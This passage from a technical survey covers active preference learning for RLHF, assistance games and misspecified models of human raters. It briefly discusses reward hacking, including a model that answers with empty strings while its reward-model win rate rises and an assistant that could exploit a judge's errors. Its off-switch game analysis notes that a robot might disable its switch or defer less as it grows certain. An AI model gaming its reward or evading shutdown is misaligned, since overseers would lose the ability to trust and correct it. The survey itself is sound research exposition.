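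Passive exploration, which shows random pairs of responses, was poorly suited to this test. An agent does well if it can recognise the best few of 100 candidate responses, but a random pair includes at least one of the top five only 10% of the time. Both responses are in the top five in about one pair out of 500.

Details of the set-up may have increased the measured saving. The reward models trained on only the latest 3,200 choices. After 30,000 choices, the passive agent had discarded almost 90% of its data, while an agent that matched its win rate after about 3,000 choices still had all of its own. A larger memory might have narrowed the gap. Every agent's win rate also levelled off, which the researchers attribute to their reward models' limited capacity. When learning curves are nearly flat, a small difference in win rate corresponds to a large difference in the number of queries.

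### Training both models as choices arrive

Asghari and colleagues trained a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model and its reward model together, updating both after every 64 choices. The simulated rater was a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro. With exploration, the policy needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match an offline pipeline that used 200,000. They compared four algorithms:

| Algorithm | Pair shown to the rater | Pairs that train the policy | Small constant added? |
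|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | Random, from the initial policy | Random | No |
| Periodic | Random, from the previous round's policy | Random | No |
| Online | Random two of 16, from the current policy | The rated pair, plus the highest- and lowest-scoring responses | Yes |
| Online with infomax | The pair of the 16 on which the ensemble disagrees most | Chosen as in the online version | Yes |

In all four, the policy learns from the reward model's estimate p of the probability that the first of two responses beats the second. Training changes the log-probability of the first response in proportion to p − 1/2 and that of the second in proportion to 1/2 − p. If p is 0.7, the first response gets a signal of +0.2 and the second −0.2. A penalty keeps the policy close to a moving average of its recent parameters.

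Earlier online algorithms improved for a while and then collapsed. Stopping early or lowering the learning rate limited the damage but gave a worse policy. Asghari and colleagues instead add a small positive constant to every signal, which they call an affirmative nudge. With a constant of 0.05, for example, the two signals above would become +0.25 and −0.15. This prevented the collapse without lowering the learning rate.

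The paper doesn't explain why the constant works. The agent samples each token from the five most likely options, and on such samples the constant tends to raise the combined probability of those five tokens. This counteracts any drift towards tokens that never appear in the samples, which may be how the constant prevents collapse, although the constant also applies to pairs that the algorithm selects for their extreme scores. If the policy instead trained on random samples from its full distribution, the constant would have no effect on average, because a policy can't make all its responses more likely at once.

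The reward model was important too. Asghari and colleagues tried updating the policy directly from choices, without one, and their best version improved somewhat on offline RLHF but fell well short of their online algorithm. One likely reason is that a reward model can score pairs that nobody has compared. After each batch of 64 choices, the online algorithm trains the policy on up to 256 different pairs, half of them from new prompts for which it requests no feedback.

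The online algorithms generate 32 responses per choice, compared with four for the offline algorithm. But the exploring agent needs only a tenth as many choices, so it generates about 640,000 responses to match the performance that the offline pipeline reaches with 800,000. It therefore saves feedback without generating more text, although running and training the ensemble adds some computation.

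### How much of the gain comes from exploration

In the 2024 experiment, the policy was fixed, so the tenfold saving came from the choice of queries and the reward model's use of uncertainty. The 2026 saving came from several changes. Asghari and colleagues report that periodic and online RLHF both did much better than offline RLHF, and that adding exploration improved the results further. Exploration therefore accounts for only part of that tenfold saving, and the paper doesn't report how much.

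The gap between the offline and online curves doesn't isolate the benefit of fresh feedback either. The online algorithm also adds the constant and trains the policy on the best and worst of sixteen responses, while the offline algorithm uses random pairs. An offline pipeline with those two features might have needed fewer than 200,000 choices.

Comparing online RLHF with and without exploration isolates the effect of exploration more cleanly. The exploring version has a larger reward head, but Asghari and colleagues found that a larger head didn't help the other algorithms. The main remaining difference is which pair of responses the rater sees. That pair also trains the policy, so infomax could help both by improving the reward model and by giving the policy more varied examples.

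Liu and colleagues compared their exploring agent, SEA, directly with passive online training. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using a reward model as the rater. SEA needed between a half and a fifth as many queries to reach the same win rates. Part of this saving comes from SEA's extra training on labels from its own reward ensemble. Without that training, the smallest model still beat passive training, but by less.

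### Why infomax lost in 2024 and was chosen in 2026

Several of the same researchers worked on both Google DeepMind papers, yet the 2026 algorithm uses infomax, which had performed worse than double Thompson sampling two years earlier. The later paper doesn't compare the two rules, so any explanation for the switch is an inference.

A plausible reason is that the improving policy already supplied good candidates. In 2024, the candidates always came from the same model, so infomax could keep requesting feedback on poor responses that the agent would never use. In 2026, the policy was learning to avoid poor responses, so feedback on any two of its sixteen candidates was more likely to be useful. The reward model also had to score the bad responses that the policy was learning to avoid, whereas in 2024 it only had to identify the best response.

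This explanation fits the results of Liu and colleagues, who also trained the policy and found that choosing pairs by uncertainty alone worked better than double Thompson sampling. They suggest that double Thompson sampling tends to pair two similarly good responses, which produce smaller updates when the policy learns directly from the pair.

Infomax may also have had better uncertainty estimates in 2026. In 2024, it searched 4,950 pairs for the highest variance, using an ensemble of ten. If the members' predictions are roughly normally distributed, a variance estimated from ten of them has a typical error of 47%, so the highest of thousands of estimates is probably far too high. The 2026 agent searched only 120 pairs and used an ensemble of 100, which reduces the typical error to 14%.

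### The thousandfold projection

Asghari and colleagues also project that their algorithm would match offline RLHF's performance at a billion choices after only a million. They get this figure by fitting a curve to each algorithm's win rate after n choices:

$$w(n) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

The constants a and b differ between the algorithms, and a larger b makes the remaining shortfall from a 100% win rate shrink faster. Under this formula, the saving grows as a power of n. It rises from 10 at 20,000 choices to 1,000 at a million only if b is about 2.2 times as large for the exploring algorithm as for the offline one. With a ratio of 1.8, the projected saving at a million choices would be about 230, and with a ratio of 2.5, it would be about 3,500.

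The experiments stopped at 200,000 choices, so the projection extends the exploring algorithm's curve to five times that number and the offline curve to 5,000 times.

The formula also assumes that both win rates approach 100%, which they can't. One of the paper's prompts is to classify a comment as positive or negative. If the baseline gives the best one-word answer, no policy can win more than half the time on that prompt. If a tenth of prompts were like this, the highest possible average would be 95%. Both curves must therefore flatten at some point, and the existing data don't show where.

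Offline RLHF is also a weak comparison at that scale, because a developer collecting a billion choices would be unlikely to collect them all on responses from the initial model. The saving relative to periodic RLHF would be more informative and almost certainly smaller.

### Other positive results

Active preference optimization chooses the prompt as well as the responses. In *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) report that it also did better than random prompt selection, both with GPT-2 on film reviews and with Gemma-2B on Anthropic's preference data.

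They also prove that choosing prompts at random can leave a policy with a gap in reward that doesn't shrink. In their example, one prompt needs information that none of the others provides. With 10,000 prompts and 100 comparisons, a random agent misses that prompt and chooses the wrong response to it at least 98% of the time, losing about 9.2 in reward. But the theorem measures the loss on the worst prompt. Averaged over all 10,000 prompts, the loss is less than 0.001, so the result matters mainly when rare failures are serious.

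*ActiveDPO* (Lin, Verma and colleagues, 2025) measures uncertainty with the language model's own gradients. In each round, the model writes three responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and the agent picks 50 of the 3,000 pairs for comparison. On Reddit summaries and long answers to questions, three models with two to seven billion parameters generally got higher rewards with this method than with random selection or two other active methods. The advantage sometimes disappeared by the last round, and Lin and colleagues expect the methods to perform more alike on larger models and noisy data. Their version of Das and colleagues' method was at a disadvantage because it never generated new responses as the policy improved.

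Lin and colleagues also found that the best data can depend on the model. They fine-tuned Gemma-2B on two datasets, then trained both versions on each of three sets of comparisons. One set produced the highest win rate for one version and the lowest for the other. If this is common, comparisons that an agent selects for one model may save less feedback when a developer reuses them for the next.

### When random selection does as well

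Some active rules do worse than choosing pairs at random. Melikidze and colleagues had 30 language models write candidate responses and used another model as the rater. They trained a separate reward model and a DPO policy on the pairs each rule selected. The table shows improvements over the starting model in percentage points. The policy column averages four tests of mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness and general answer quality.

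| Rule for choosing pairs | Policy | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Infomax | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| Double reversed Thompson sampling | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| Always a large Qwen model against a small one | 13.7 | 10.0 |

Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 0.8 points for policies and 2 points for reward models as noise, so infomax's lead over random selection in the second column is within the noise. Double reversed Thompson sampling pairs a response that looks good with one that looks bad. Policies trained on 5,000 to 10,000 of its comparisons beat those trained on 60,000 random ones. The saving in feedback was much smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 comparisons to match those trained on a full dataset collected without active selection.

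The method in the last row of the table uses no feedback and labels the larger model's response as the better one. It produced the best policy but by far the worst reward model. A high score after DPO is therefore weak evidence that an agent has chosen informative questions, because a policy can also improve by imitating a stronger model and avoiding a weaker one's mistakes.

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest null result. It tests a rule based on a 2024 method by William Muldrew and colleagues, which first selects the prompts on which the policy's responses vary most, then the response pairs with the largest difference in implicit reward. The table shows win rates over the starting policy after online DPO for harmlessness, averaged over several runs.

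| Rater | Model | Random selection | Active selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork reward model | Llama-3.2-3B | 77.1% | 72.7% |
| Skywork reward model | Qwen3-1.7B | 60.9% | 61.5% |
| Skywork reward model | Gemma-2B | 73.6% | 72.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | Llama-3.2-3B | 85.5% | 78.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-1.7B | 85.1% | 66.4% |

Active selection helped mainly by preventing occasional collapses in training. When Gemma-2B trained with the Beaver reward model as the rater, random selection lowered its accuracy on standard benchmarks by an average of 9.6 points, with huge variation between runs, while active selection left it almost unchanged.

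The active rule took 181 seconds per cycle of selection and training, against 9 for random selection. Oh and colleagues consider this twentyfold increase hard to justify, but that depends on the price of feedback. At an assumed $3 an hour for the processor, the extra time costs about 14 cents per cycle. That isn't worth paying if an AI rater's answers cost almost nothing and the active rule doesn't improve the policy. If the rule worked, the extra cost would be trivial compared with the price of expert human feedback.

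This result is little evidence about infomax or Thompson sampling, because the rule keeps no posterior over rewards. Lin and colleagues criticise Muldrew and colleagues' method because a large difference in estimated reward often means that the policy already ranks the two responses correctly. The method did worse than random selection in their tests on Llama-2. Liu and colleagues found that the method's advantage over passive training was large with one billion parameters and had almost vanished with 6.9 billion. Melikidze and colleagues got good results from pairs with large differences, perhaps because responses from their 30 models differed much more in quality than responses from one policy can.

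### Simulated raters and recorded human choices

Changing the simulated rater can change how the methods rank. When Liu and colleagues replaced their reward model with GPT-4o-mini, Muldrew and colleagues' method started well but finished behind passive training. XPO, which adds an exploration bonus to DPO, finished ahead of passive training, although it had fallen behind with the larger models under the original rater. SEA still did best.

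Using the same rater for training and evaluation can also hide failures. In one of Oh and colleagues' runs, Gemma-2B's responses averaged 206 characters at first, but by step 500 it answered every sampled prompt with an empty string. Meanwhile, its win rate according to the reward model it had trained against rose above 70%. Asghari and colleagues also use one simulator for both training and evaluation. The sample answers in their paper are coherent, so their model didn't collapse in this way, but their win rates wouldn't reveal subtler differences between the simulator's preferences and people's.

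Outside researchers can't easily check the 2026 result. The prompts come from an internal Google collection, and Asghari and colleagues say they do not intend "to provide sufficient detail to reproduce our results". For example, they do not give the value of the constant that prevents collapse.

The closest evidence from human feedback uses choices people had already made. Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024) report in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* that earlier attempts to use Bayesian active learning for preference modeling had fallen short of expectations. Their method selects comparisons that the preference model is uncertain about and spreads them over different kinds of prompts. On two datasets of human preferences, it needed 33% to 68% fewer labels, a reduction by a factor of about 1.5 to 3.

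These labels contain real human disagreement and error, which makes the test more realistic than one with a simulated rater. But an agent that works from recorded choices can select only pairs that someone has already compared, so it can't ask about new responses from an improving policy, as the 2026 algorithm can. The test also leaves out the effort of answering. Infomax often selects responses that differ greatly in content or reasoning, and people may need longer to compare them than two random ones, which would reduce the saving in labelling time.

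## Agents that act on one belief about the person and the environment

Most of the agents in these experiments represent their uncertainty about people in a reward model and choose actions with a separate policy. An agent can instead hold one belief about both what a person wants and how the environment responds, and plan directly from that belief. So far this is practical only in small environments and games, where it has led to regret guarantees and an assistant that people found helpful.

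### Dueling posterior sampling

Thompson sampling with one draw per episode needs to see rewards. Novoseller, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, adapt it to an agent that learns only which of two episodes a person preferred. The environment has a limited number of states and actions. In each round, the agent does the following:

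1. Draw transition probabilities from the posterior about the environment, and a reward for every action in every state from the posterior about the person.
2. Compute the best policy for that draw.
3. Make a second, independent draw and compute its best policy too.
4. Follow each policy for one episode and ask the person which episode was better.
5. Update both posteriors.

To learn about the environment, the agent only has to count how often each action led from one state to another. The person's answer is harder to use because it concerns a whole episode, and the agent has to work out which actions deserve the credit. Novoseller and colleagues assume that an episode's total reward is the sum of the rewards for its actions. Let x be the difference between the two episodes' action counts, and let y be 1/2 if the person preferred the second episode and −1/2 otherwise. A linear regression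 then estimates the rewards:

$$\hat r = M^{-1}\sum_i y_i x_i, \qquad M = \lambda I + \sum_i x_i x_i^\top$$

Suppose one episode uses action A twice and B once, a second uses B once and C twice, and the person prefers the second. With λ = 1, the estimated rewards are −0.11 for A, 0 for B and 0.11 for C. The standard deviation of the difference between C's reward and A's falls from 1.41 to 0.47. The agent learns nothing about B's reward, because both episodes use B once, and nothing about the sum of A's and C's rewards.

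The agent draws its rewards from a normal distribution centred on these estimates, with covariance β²M⁻¹. The factor β widens the distribution, as the proof requires. If the reward vector has length at most 1 and the guarantee may fail with probability 5%, β starts at about 3.4. The regression also assumes that the probability of a choice rises linearly with the difference in reward, whereas the Bradley–Terry curve flattens at large differences. The agent therefore samples from an approximation to the posterior, even in this small setting.

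Novoseller and colleagues prove that, with high probability, regret over T steps eventually grows like

$$S\sqrt{2AT\log A}$$

for S states and A actions. Their proof bounds the information ratio, as Russo and Van Roy's does for Thompson sampling. Standard proofs for linear bandits don't carry over, because the agent loses reward on both episodes but learns only from the difference between them. The guarantee is asymptotic, since it relies on the agent's beliefs about the environment having settled. Even read as an ordinary bound, it says little at first. With six states, two actions and episodes of 50 steps, it drops below the worst conceivable regret only after about 10,000 comparisons.

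The simulations were more encouraging. On three tasks with computed preferences, the method clearly beat an older preference-based algorithm and came close to a Thompson sampling agent that saw every reward. One task, RiverSwim, offers a small reward nearby and a larger one that takes persistence to reach. Most versions of the method did better on this task when the simulated person made some mistakes than when they made almost none, because the mistakes helped the agent leave the small reward. The agent had to learn a separate reward for every action in every state. That meant 300 rewards in the largest task, which had 100 states and three actions, and it would not be feasible for text.

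### Old comparisons from a fallible rater

Developers often already have a set of comparisons and care only about the final policy. *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2026) presents Posterior Sampling for Preference Learning (PSPL), which is designed for this case. PSPL also plans for two independent draws and asks for a comparison, but it starts with a posterior fitted to the existing data. Its measure of success is simple regret, the amount by which the final policy falls short of the best one.

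PSPL describes the rater's competence with two numbers. The number β measures how deliberately the rater chooses, from random answers at β = 0 to complete consistency as β grows. The number λ measures how well the rater knows the true reward weights θ. The rater's own weights ϑ equal θ plus normal errors with standard deviation 1/λ, and the probability of preferring episode τ to τ′ is

$$P(\tau \succ \tau') = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\phi(\tau)-\phi(\tau'))^\top \vartheta\big)$$

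where φ lists an episode's features.

Averaging over many answers removes the effect of a rater's careless mistakes, but not of the rater's mistaken beliefs. Suppose the agent's prior for one weight has a standard deviation of 1, and λ is 2. However many questions the rater answers, the agent's posterior standard deviation can't fall below 0.45, because the agent can learn from the answers only what the rater thinks the weight is. An agent that ignored λ would become certain that the rater's mistaken value was correct.

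Agnihotri and colleagues prove a bound on simple regret that falls roughly like √(S²AH³/K) after K new comparisons of episodes with H steps, and exponentially with the size of the original dataset. As stated, the theorem conflicts with their model of the rater. The same rater supplies the old and the new comparisons, so more comparisons cannot correct the rater's mistaken beliefs. If a feature's true weight is 0.5 and λ is 2, the rater has a 16% chance of thinking the feature is bad. If so, the agent will learn to avoid the feature, yet the bound still falls to zero. The guarantee is believable only for raters who know the true reward almost exactly.

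The exact posterior has no convenient formula, so PSPL approximates each draw by refitting its model to altered data. It keeps each new comparison with probability 0.75 and each old one with probability 0.6, and shifts the prior at random. This resembles the noisy data and random priors in Osband and colleagues' ensembles. Agnihotri and colleagues chose the two probabilities for performance. With plenty of data, these values should make the draws only about 58% and 82% as spread out, respectively, as draws from the exact posterior, so the agent explores less than it would with true Thompson sampling.

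When both methods started with the old comparisons, PSPL had lower regret than dueling posterior sampling on RiverSwim and on Mountain Car, in which a weak car has to build up speed to climb a hill. Regret also fell as the simulated rater became better informed or more deliberate. But the main test of the two methods set λ to 50, so the rater's weights were off by only about 0.02. PSPL needs values for β and λ, which a developer would have to estimate.

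In both methods, the agent requests a comparison after every pair of episodes, without assessing whether the question is worth the person's time.

### Assistance games

In an assistance game, a person and an AI assistant act in the same environment and receive the same reward, but only the person knows what that reward depends on. If θ stands for the person's goal, s for the state, and a^H and a^R for the actions of the human and the assistant, the assistant tries to maximise

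$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t-1}R(s_t,a^H_t,a^R_t;\theta)\right]$$

without seeing θ. It learns about θ from what the person does.

Given a model of how people act for each possible goal, this becomes a problem of planning over beliefs, as in the exact plan for the two slot machines. A question is an ordinary action that takes time, brings no immediate reward and changes what the assistant will do later. The assistant compares asking, waiting for more evidence and acting at once within the same plan. It doesn't have to calculate the value of information separately or assume that the next question will be the last.

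Rohin Shah and colleagues argued for this approach in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020). They contrast it with systems that first learn a reward and then act on it. Such a system has to ask all its questions before the task begins, so they can't depend on what happens during the task. In one of their examples, a robot making an apple pie may find worms in the apples, and it doesn't know whether the person wants wormy apples in the compost or in the rubbish.

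Suppose there is a 20% chance of worms, the robot's belief gives each of the two bins an equal chance of being right, the penalty for using the wrong bin is 1, and the penalty for asking a question is 0.2. If the robot asks before it starts, the penalty is 0.2. If it never asks and guesses when worms turn up, the average penalty is 0.1. If it asks only when worms turn up, the average penalty is 0.04. With fifty possible surprises of this kind, a robot that asks in advance would need fifty questions, although only about ten of the surprises would happen.

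The robot can also make progress before it asks anything. If the person is out and hasn't chosen a filling, the robot can make the pastry, which every pie needs, and leave the filling until they return. It can also learn some preferences without asking. Shah argues in *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World* that a place where people have been living already reflects what they want. For example, if the compost bin is full of wormy apples, the robot can infer that the next wormy apple should go there too.

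Some reward learners don't ask all their questions at the start. Myers and colleagues' simulated car asked questions while driving, and online RLHF alternates between collecting feedback and training. But the car calculated the value of each question as if it were the last, and in RLHF the people who give feedback are usually not the users the policy later has to help.

### The off-switch game

A person's decision to stop an agent is also information about what the person wants. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot with a plan whose value to a human is U. The robot can carry out the plan at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the plan and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

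A human who never makes mistakes allows the plan exactly when U is positive. The advantage of waiting is then

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)] - \max(\mathbb{E}[U],0)$$

This is the value of learning whether U is positive, so it can't be negative. Suppose the plan is worth either 1 or −1. The table also includes a human whose decisions follow the logistic curve and are right 73% of the time.

| Robot's probability that the plan is good | Best value without waiting | Advantage of waiting, faultless human | Advantage of waiting, noisy human |
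|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.23 |
| 70% | 0.4 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| 90% | 0.8 | 0.10 | −0.17 |
| 100% | 1.0 | 0 | −0.27 |

The human's veto is most useful to a robot that is unsure. A robot that is already certain gains nothing from the veto, and does worse with it if the human might make a mistake.

The numbers can be negative because the robot has to accept the human's decision, even a wrong one. This doesn't contradict the theorem that free information never hurts, which assumes that an agent may disregard what it learns. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, where it would be irresponsible to offer the child an off switch.

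For a normally distributed belief about U with mean μ and variance σ², they separate the two effects:

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\,P(\text{the human overrules the robot})$$

Here π(U) is the probability that the human allows a plan worth U, and π′ is its slope. The gain from waiting grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how strongly the human's decision depends on U. The loss from waiting is what the robot would expect to lose if someone overruled it at random. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops the assumptions about the shape of the robot's belief and of the human's errors, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

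A designer could make a robot defer more by exaggerating its uncertainty, but this makes the robot less useful. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and extra uncertainty reduced that value more when the robot had more actions to choose from.

The off-switch game has only one decision, and the robot can learn only from the human's response. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide. The robot also has less incentive to wait as it becomes more certain, even if it is certain of something false because its model of the person is wrong.

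### AssistanceZero

Earlier experiments with assistance games had about ten possible goals. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, built a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, based on the building game Minecraft. A person sees the blueprint of a house and builds it on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 places. The assistant can't see the blueprint. It can move around, place blocks, break blocks or do nothing. A correct block adds 1 to the shared reward and a wrong one subtracts 1.

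The assistant can't ask questions in words, so the game tests its ability to watch and act more than its ability to ask. But placing a block can work like a question. In one game, the assistant built the walls too high, the person broke a single block, and the assistant removed the other extra blocks.

Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. The assistant built 0% of the house, and the best of several modified versions built 7%. PPO had to use the same noisy reward to learn both how to guess the goal and how to act on that guess, and the reward also depended on the person's actions. Early in training, most of the blocks the assistant placed were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing.

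AssistanceZero separates guessing from acting but uses both in one plan. A neural network reads the history of the game and produces four outputs:

- probabilities for the assistant's next action;
- an estimate of the total reward still to come;
- probabilities for the type of block at each place in the finished house;
- probabilities for the person's next action.

The planner uses these predictions to simulate many possible continuations of the game, like AlphaZero, a program that mastered Go and chess. Training then moves the network's action probabilities towards the planner's choices, and its other predictions towards what happened in the game. A network that predicts hidden houses as well as possible, from games with simulated people, has in effect learned a posterior, although no part of the program applies Bayes' rule explicitly. The prior comes from the training houses and the likelihood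 from the simulated people.

With one simulated person, the assistant built 27% of the house and cut the person's building actions from 200 to 158. It did just as well when it used only the trained network, without searching during the game.

Laidlaw and colleagues also compared it with two kinds of imitation. One assistant learned to predict what people would build next, much as a code-completion tool does. They then trained that model further to copy an expert human assistant, which corresponds to the supervised stage before RLHF. This table uses a more realistic simulated person:

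| Assistant | House completed | Person's building actions | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Predicts the person's actions | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Also copies an expert assistant | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

In a study with real people, each participant built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the expert-copying assistant, with AssistanceZero and with a human expert, in random order. They rated the expert-copying assistant's helpfulness at 1.7 out of 5, AssistanceZero's at 3.1 and the human expert's at 4.0. They needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone.

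The comparison leaves out RLHF. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that it doesn't fit the game well, because a rater would have to judge single actions, more than half of which are movements. The results therefore show that planning under uncertainty beat imitation here, but not that it beats a policy trained on comparisons.

### The cost, and a proposal for language models

The assistant needs a model of how people behave, and good models were hard to get. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people in 18 sessions and tested eight models. After ten minutes, people working alone had finished 80% of a house, compared with 99% for a model trained purely to maximise reward and 41% for one trained purely to imitate people. A model that combined imitation with planning finished 75% and became the training partner. People's behaviour may also change as they learn what they like. *The Assistive Multi-Armed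 Bandit* (2019) finds that an assistant that ignores this can be worse than having no assistant.

An agent can avoid part of this problem by not estimating the person's reward. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) notes that a slightly wrong reward estimate can lead to directly harmful behaviour. Its assistant instead tries to increase the person's influence over what happens.

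Acting on one belief about both the person and the environment can also require a lot of computation. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, by Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, studies a repeated game in which the assistant sees only the human's actions. It gives efficient algorithms for both players that approach at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the value of the best joint strategy, and proves that guaranteeing a larger fraction is computationally intractable. This is a worst-case result, so an assistant may do much better on tasks with a helpful structure, such as those in houses.

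For language models, Laidlaw and colleagues propose treating each message in a conversation as an action. Developers would write a large set of task descriptions and hide them from the assistant. One language model would play the user, working from a task description, and another would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed the task. For programming, hidden tests could replace the judge. The assistant's reward would cover the whole conversation, so asking a clarifying question would increase it whenever the answer improved the final result enough. Fooling the simulated user would not increase the reward, because the judge would evaluate the result against the real task.

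Laidlaw and colleagues did not test this proposal. It would remove the division between a model that represents uncertainty and a policy that doesn't use it, but the assistant would train against two imitations of people, a simulated user and a judge. The assistant could learn to exploit the judge's errors, just as a policy can exploit a reward model's errors, and the quality of its questions would be limited by the quality of the simulated user's answers.

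## When the assumed model of the person is wrong

Agents that question real people also depend on a model of how people answer, usually the Bradley–Terry model. A Bayesian agent explores only while its posterior is wide, and the posterior narrows as answers arrive even if that model is wrong.

### A bias of 0.3

Suppose response B is worth 0, but people rate it 0.3 too high on average, perhaps because it flatters them. Each rating also has random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The agent allows for the noise but not the bias, and it starts with a flat prior over B's value. It knows that response A is worth 0.15, so A is the better choice. The table shows the agent's beliefs if the ratings of B average exactly 0.3.

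| Ratings of B | Standard deviation | Distance from the truth, in standard deviations | Agent's probability that A is better | Value of learning B's true reward, by the agent's calculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.20 | 1.5 | 23% | 0.026 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 3 | 7% | 0.003 |
| 400 | 0.05 | 6 | 0.1% | 0.00002 |

The figures in the last column are per later decision. The true figure is 0.15 in every row, because the agent keeps choosing B. After 400 ratings, with a thousand decisions ahead, the agent would give up at most 0.02 for information that is worth 150.

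Comparisons remove a bias that raises both responses equally, but not one that favours flattering responses over plain ones.

The agent does better if it treats the bias as a second unknown, for example with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.3. After 400 ratings, the standard deviation of its estimate of B's reward is 0.304, and further ratings can't bring it below 0.3. PSPL's allowance for a rater's mistaken beliefs has the same effect. The agent now estimates that learning B's true reward would be worth 0.06 per decision, and it can calculate that more ratings of the same kind won't reveal it. If it gets 25 ratings from a source it knows to be unbiased, its estimate of B's reward falls to 0.09 on average and it switches to A. An agent that pooled those 25 ratings with the other 400 would still estimate 0.28.

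The repair depends on a realistic prior for the bias. If the designer had expected biases of about 0.05, the 25 trusted ratings would have lowered the estimate only to 0.27.

### How much a small error matters

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that an agent learning from demonstrations can get a person's reward badly wrong even when the person behaves almost exactly as the model assumes. They show how to construct such a hypothetical person for any dataset of continuous actions. The construction changes the person's behaviour at precisely the actions in the dataset, which is unlikely to happen by chance.

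The encouraging result applies if the log-probability of the person's behaviour curves downward in the reward parameters by at least some constant c. The expected squared error in the reward is then at most 2/c times the KL divergence between real and assumed behaviour. For the biased ratings, c is 1 and the divergence is 0.045, so the limit is 0.09, exactly 0.3 squared. The limit is on the squared error, so halving the error it allows requires a model of the person with a quarter of the divergence.

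For comparisons, c becomes very small when one response is much better than the other. Suppose people press the wrong button 1% of the time. An agent that doesn't allow for this will estimate a true difference of 1 as 0.98, but a true difference of 6 as 4.4.

*Human irrationality* (2021) simulated people with several kinds of irrationality and found that assuming the wrong kind damaged reward inference far more than the irrationality itself did. For example, a short-sighted person may walk to a small reward nearby without noticing a larger one further away, and a robot that assumes foresight will conclude that the two are worth about the same. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) describes a shopper who buys a product in flashy packaging because they had no real chance to judge the cheaper one. A robot that doesn't account for this will infer that the shopper likes flashy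 packaging. In the most extreme cases, this kind of mistake makes the robot update strongly towards the opposite of the true reward.

### Choosing questions with a wrong model

An active agent uses its model both to choose questions and to interpret the answers. *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying* (Tang, Sloman and Kaski, 2025) shows that errors in the model can therefore do damage at both steps.

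The earlier example in which people like detail only up to a point shows how. The true reward is 4d − d², where d is the amount of detail, and the agent assumes a straight line. Suppose d ranges from 0 to 3 and the agent asks for ratings. The most informative ratings for fitting a straight line are at the two ends of the range, where the true rewards are 0 and 3, so the agent learns the line r = d. Its mean squared error over the range is 2.7. Ratings spread evenly over the range would have given r = d + 1.5, with an error of 0.45, the lowest possible for a straight line. The agent also can't discover its mistake from ratings at the ends, because a straight line fits any two points.

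Expected information gain has no term that prevents this. Tang and colleagues add two terms to it. One favours questions that resemble the cases the model will later be used on, and the other favours data likely to shift the fitted model in a direction that offsets its error. In their experiments, the combined criterion did better than selecting for information, for representativeness, or for both.

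Active selection can also create a net bias from errors that would otherwise cancel on average. Suppose an AI judge overrates formal answers by 10 percentage points on legal questions and underrates them by 10 on requests for poems. With equal numbers of each, the errors cancel. If an agent finds legal questions more informative and makes them 80% of its queries, its feedback has a net bias of 6 points in favour of formality.

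Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, therefore estimate the reward and the judge's bias together, using some trusted human labels. If A is the information that the comparisons carry about the reward when the bias is known, D the information about the bias, and C the overlap between them, then the useful information about the reward is

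$$I = A - C D^{-1} C^\top$$

Suppose an agent has ten comparisons in which the more accurate response is also the longer one, and each carries one unit of information. If the judge may have an unknown preference for length, A, C and D are all 10 and the useful information is zero. Adding ten comparisons in which the responses are equally long raises A to 20 and leaves C and D unchanged, so the useful information becomes 10.

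Du and colleagues used 17 AI judges to test their method on recorded comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between anonymous chatbots. The method had 29.1% less regret than a version that ignored the overlap when choosing comparisons, and 59% less than random selection. But they measured regret against a reward fitted to other human choices, and accuracy on new human choices was nearly the same as with random selection (58.3% against 58.2%). The method also needed 8,575 earlier comparisons with both human and judge labels to learn what forms the judges' biases take. In simulations with too little of this earlier data, the version that ignored the overlap did better.

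### Tastes for agreement, length and jargon

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, measured such biases directly. A language model rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time, such as length, jargon or vagueness, while keeping the rest similar. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. The preferences of four reward models differed from the human majority's on 39.4% of pairs overall, and on more than half of the jargon and vagueness pairs.

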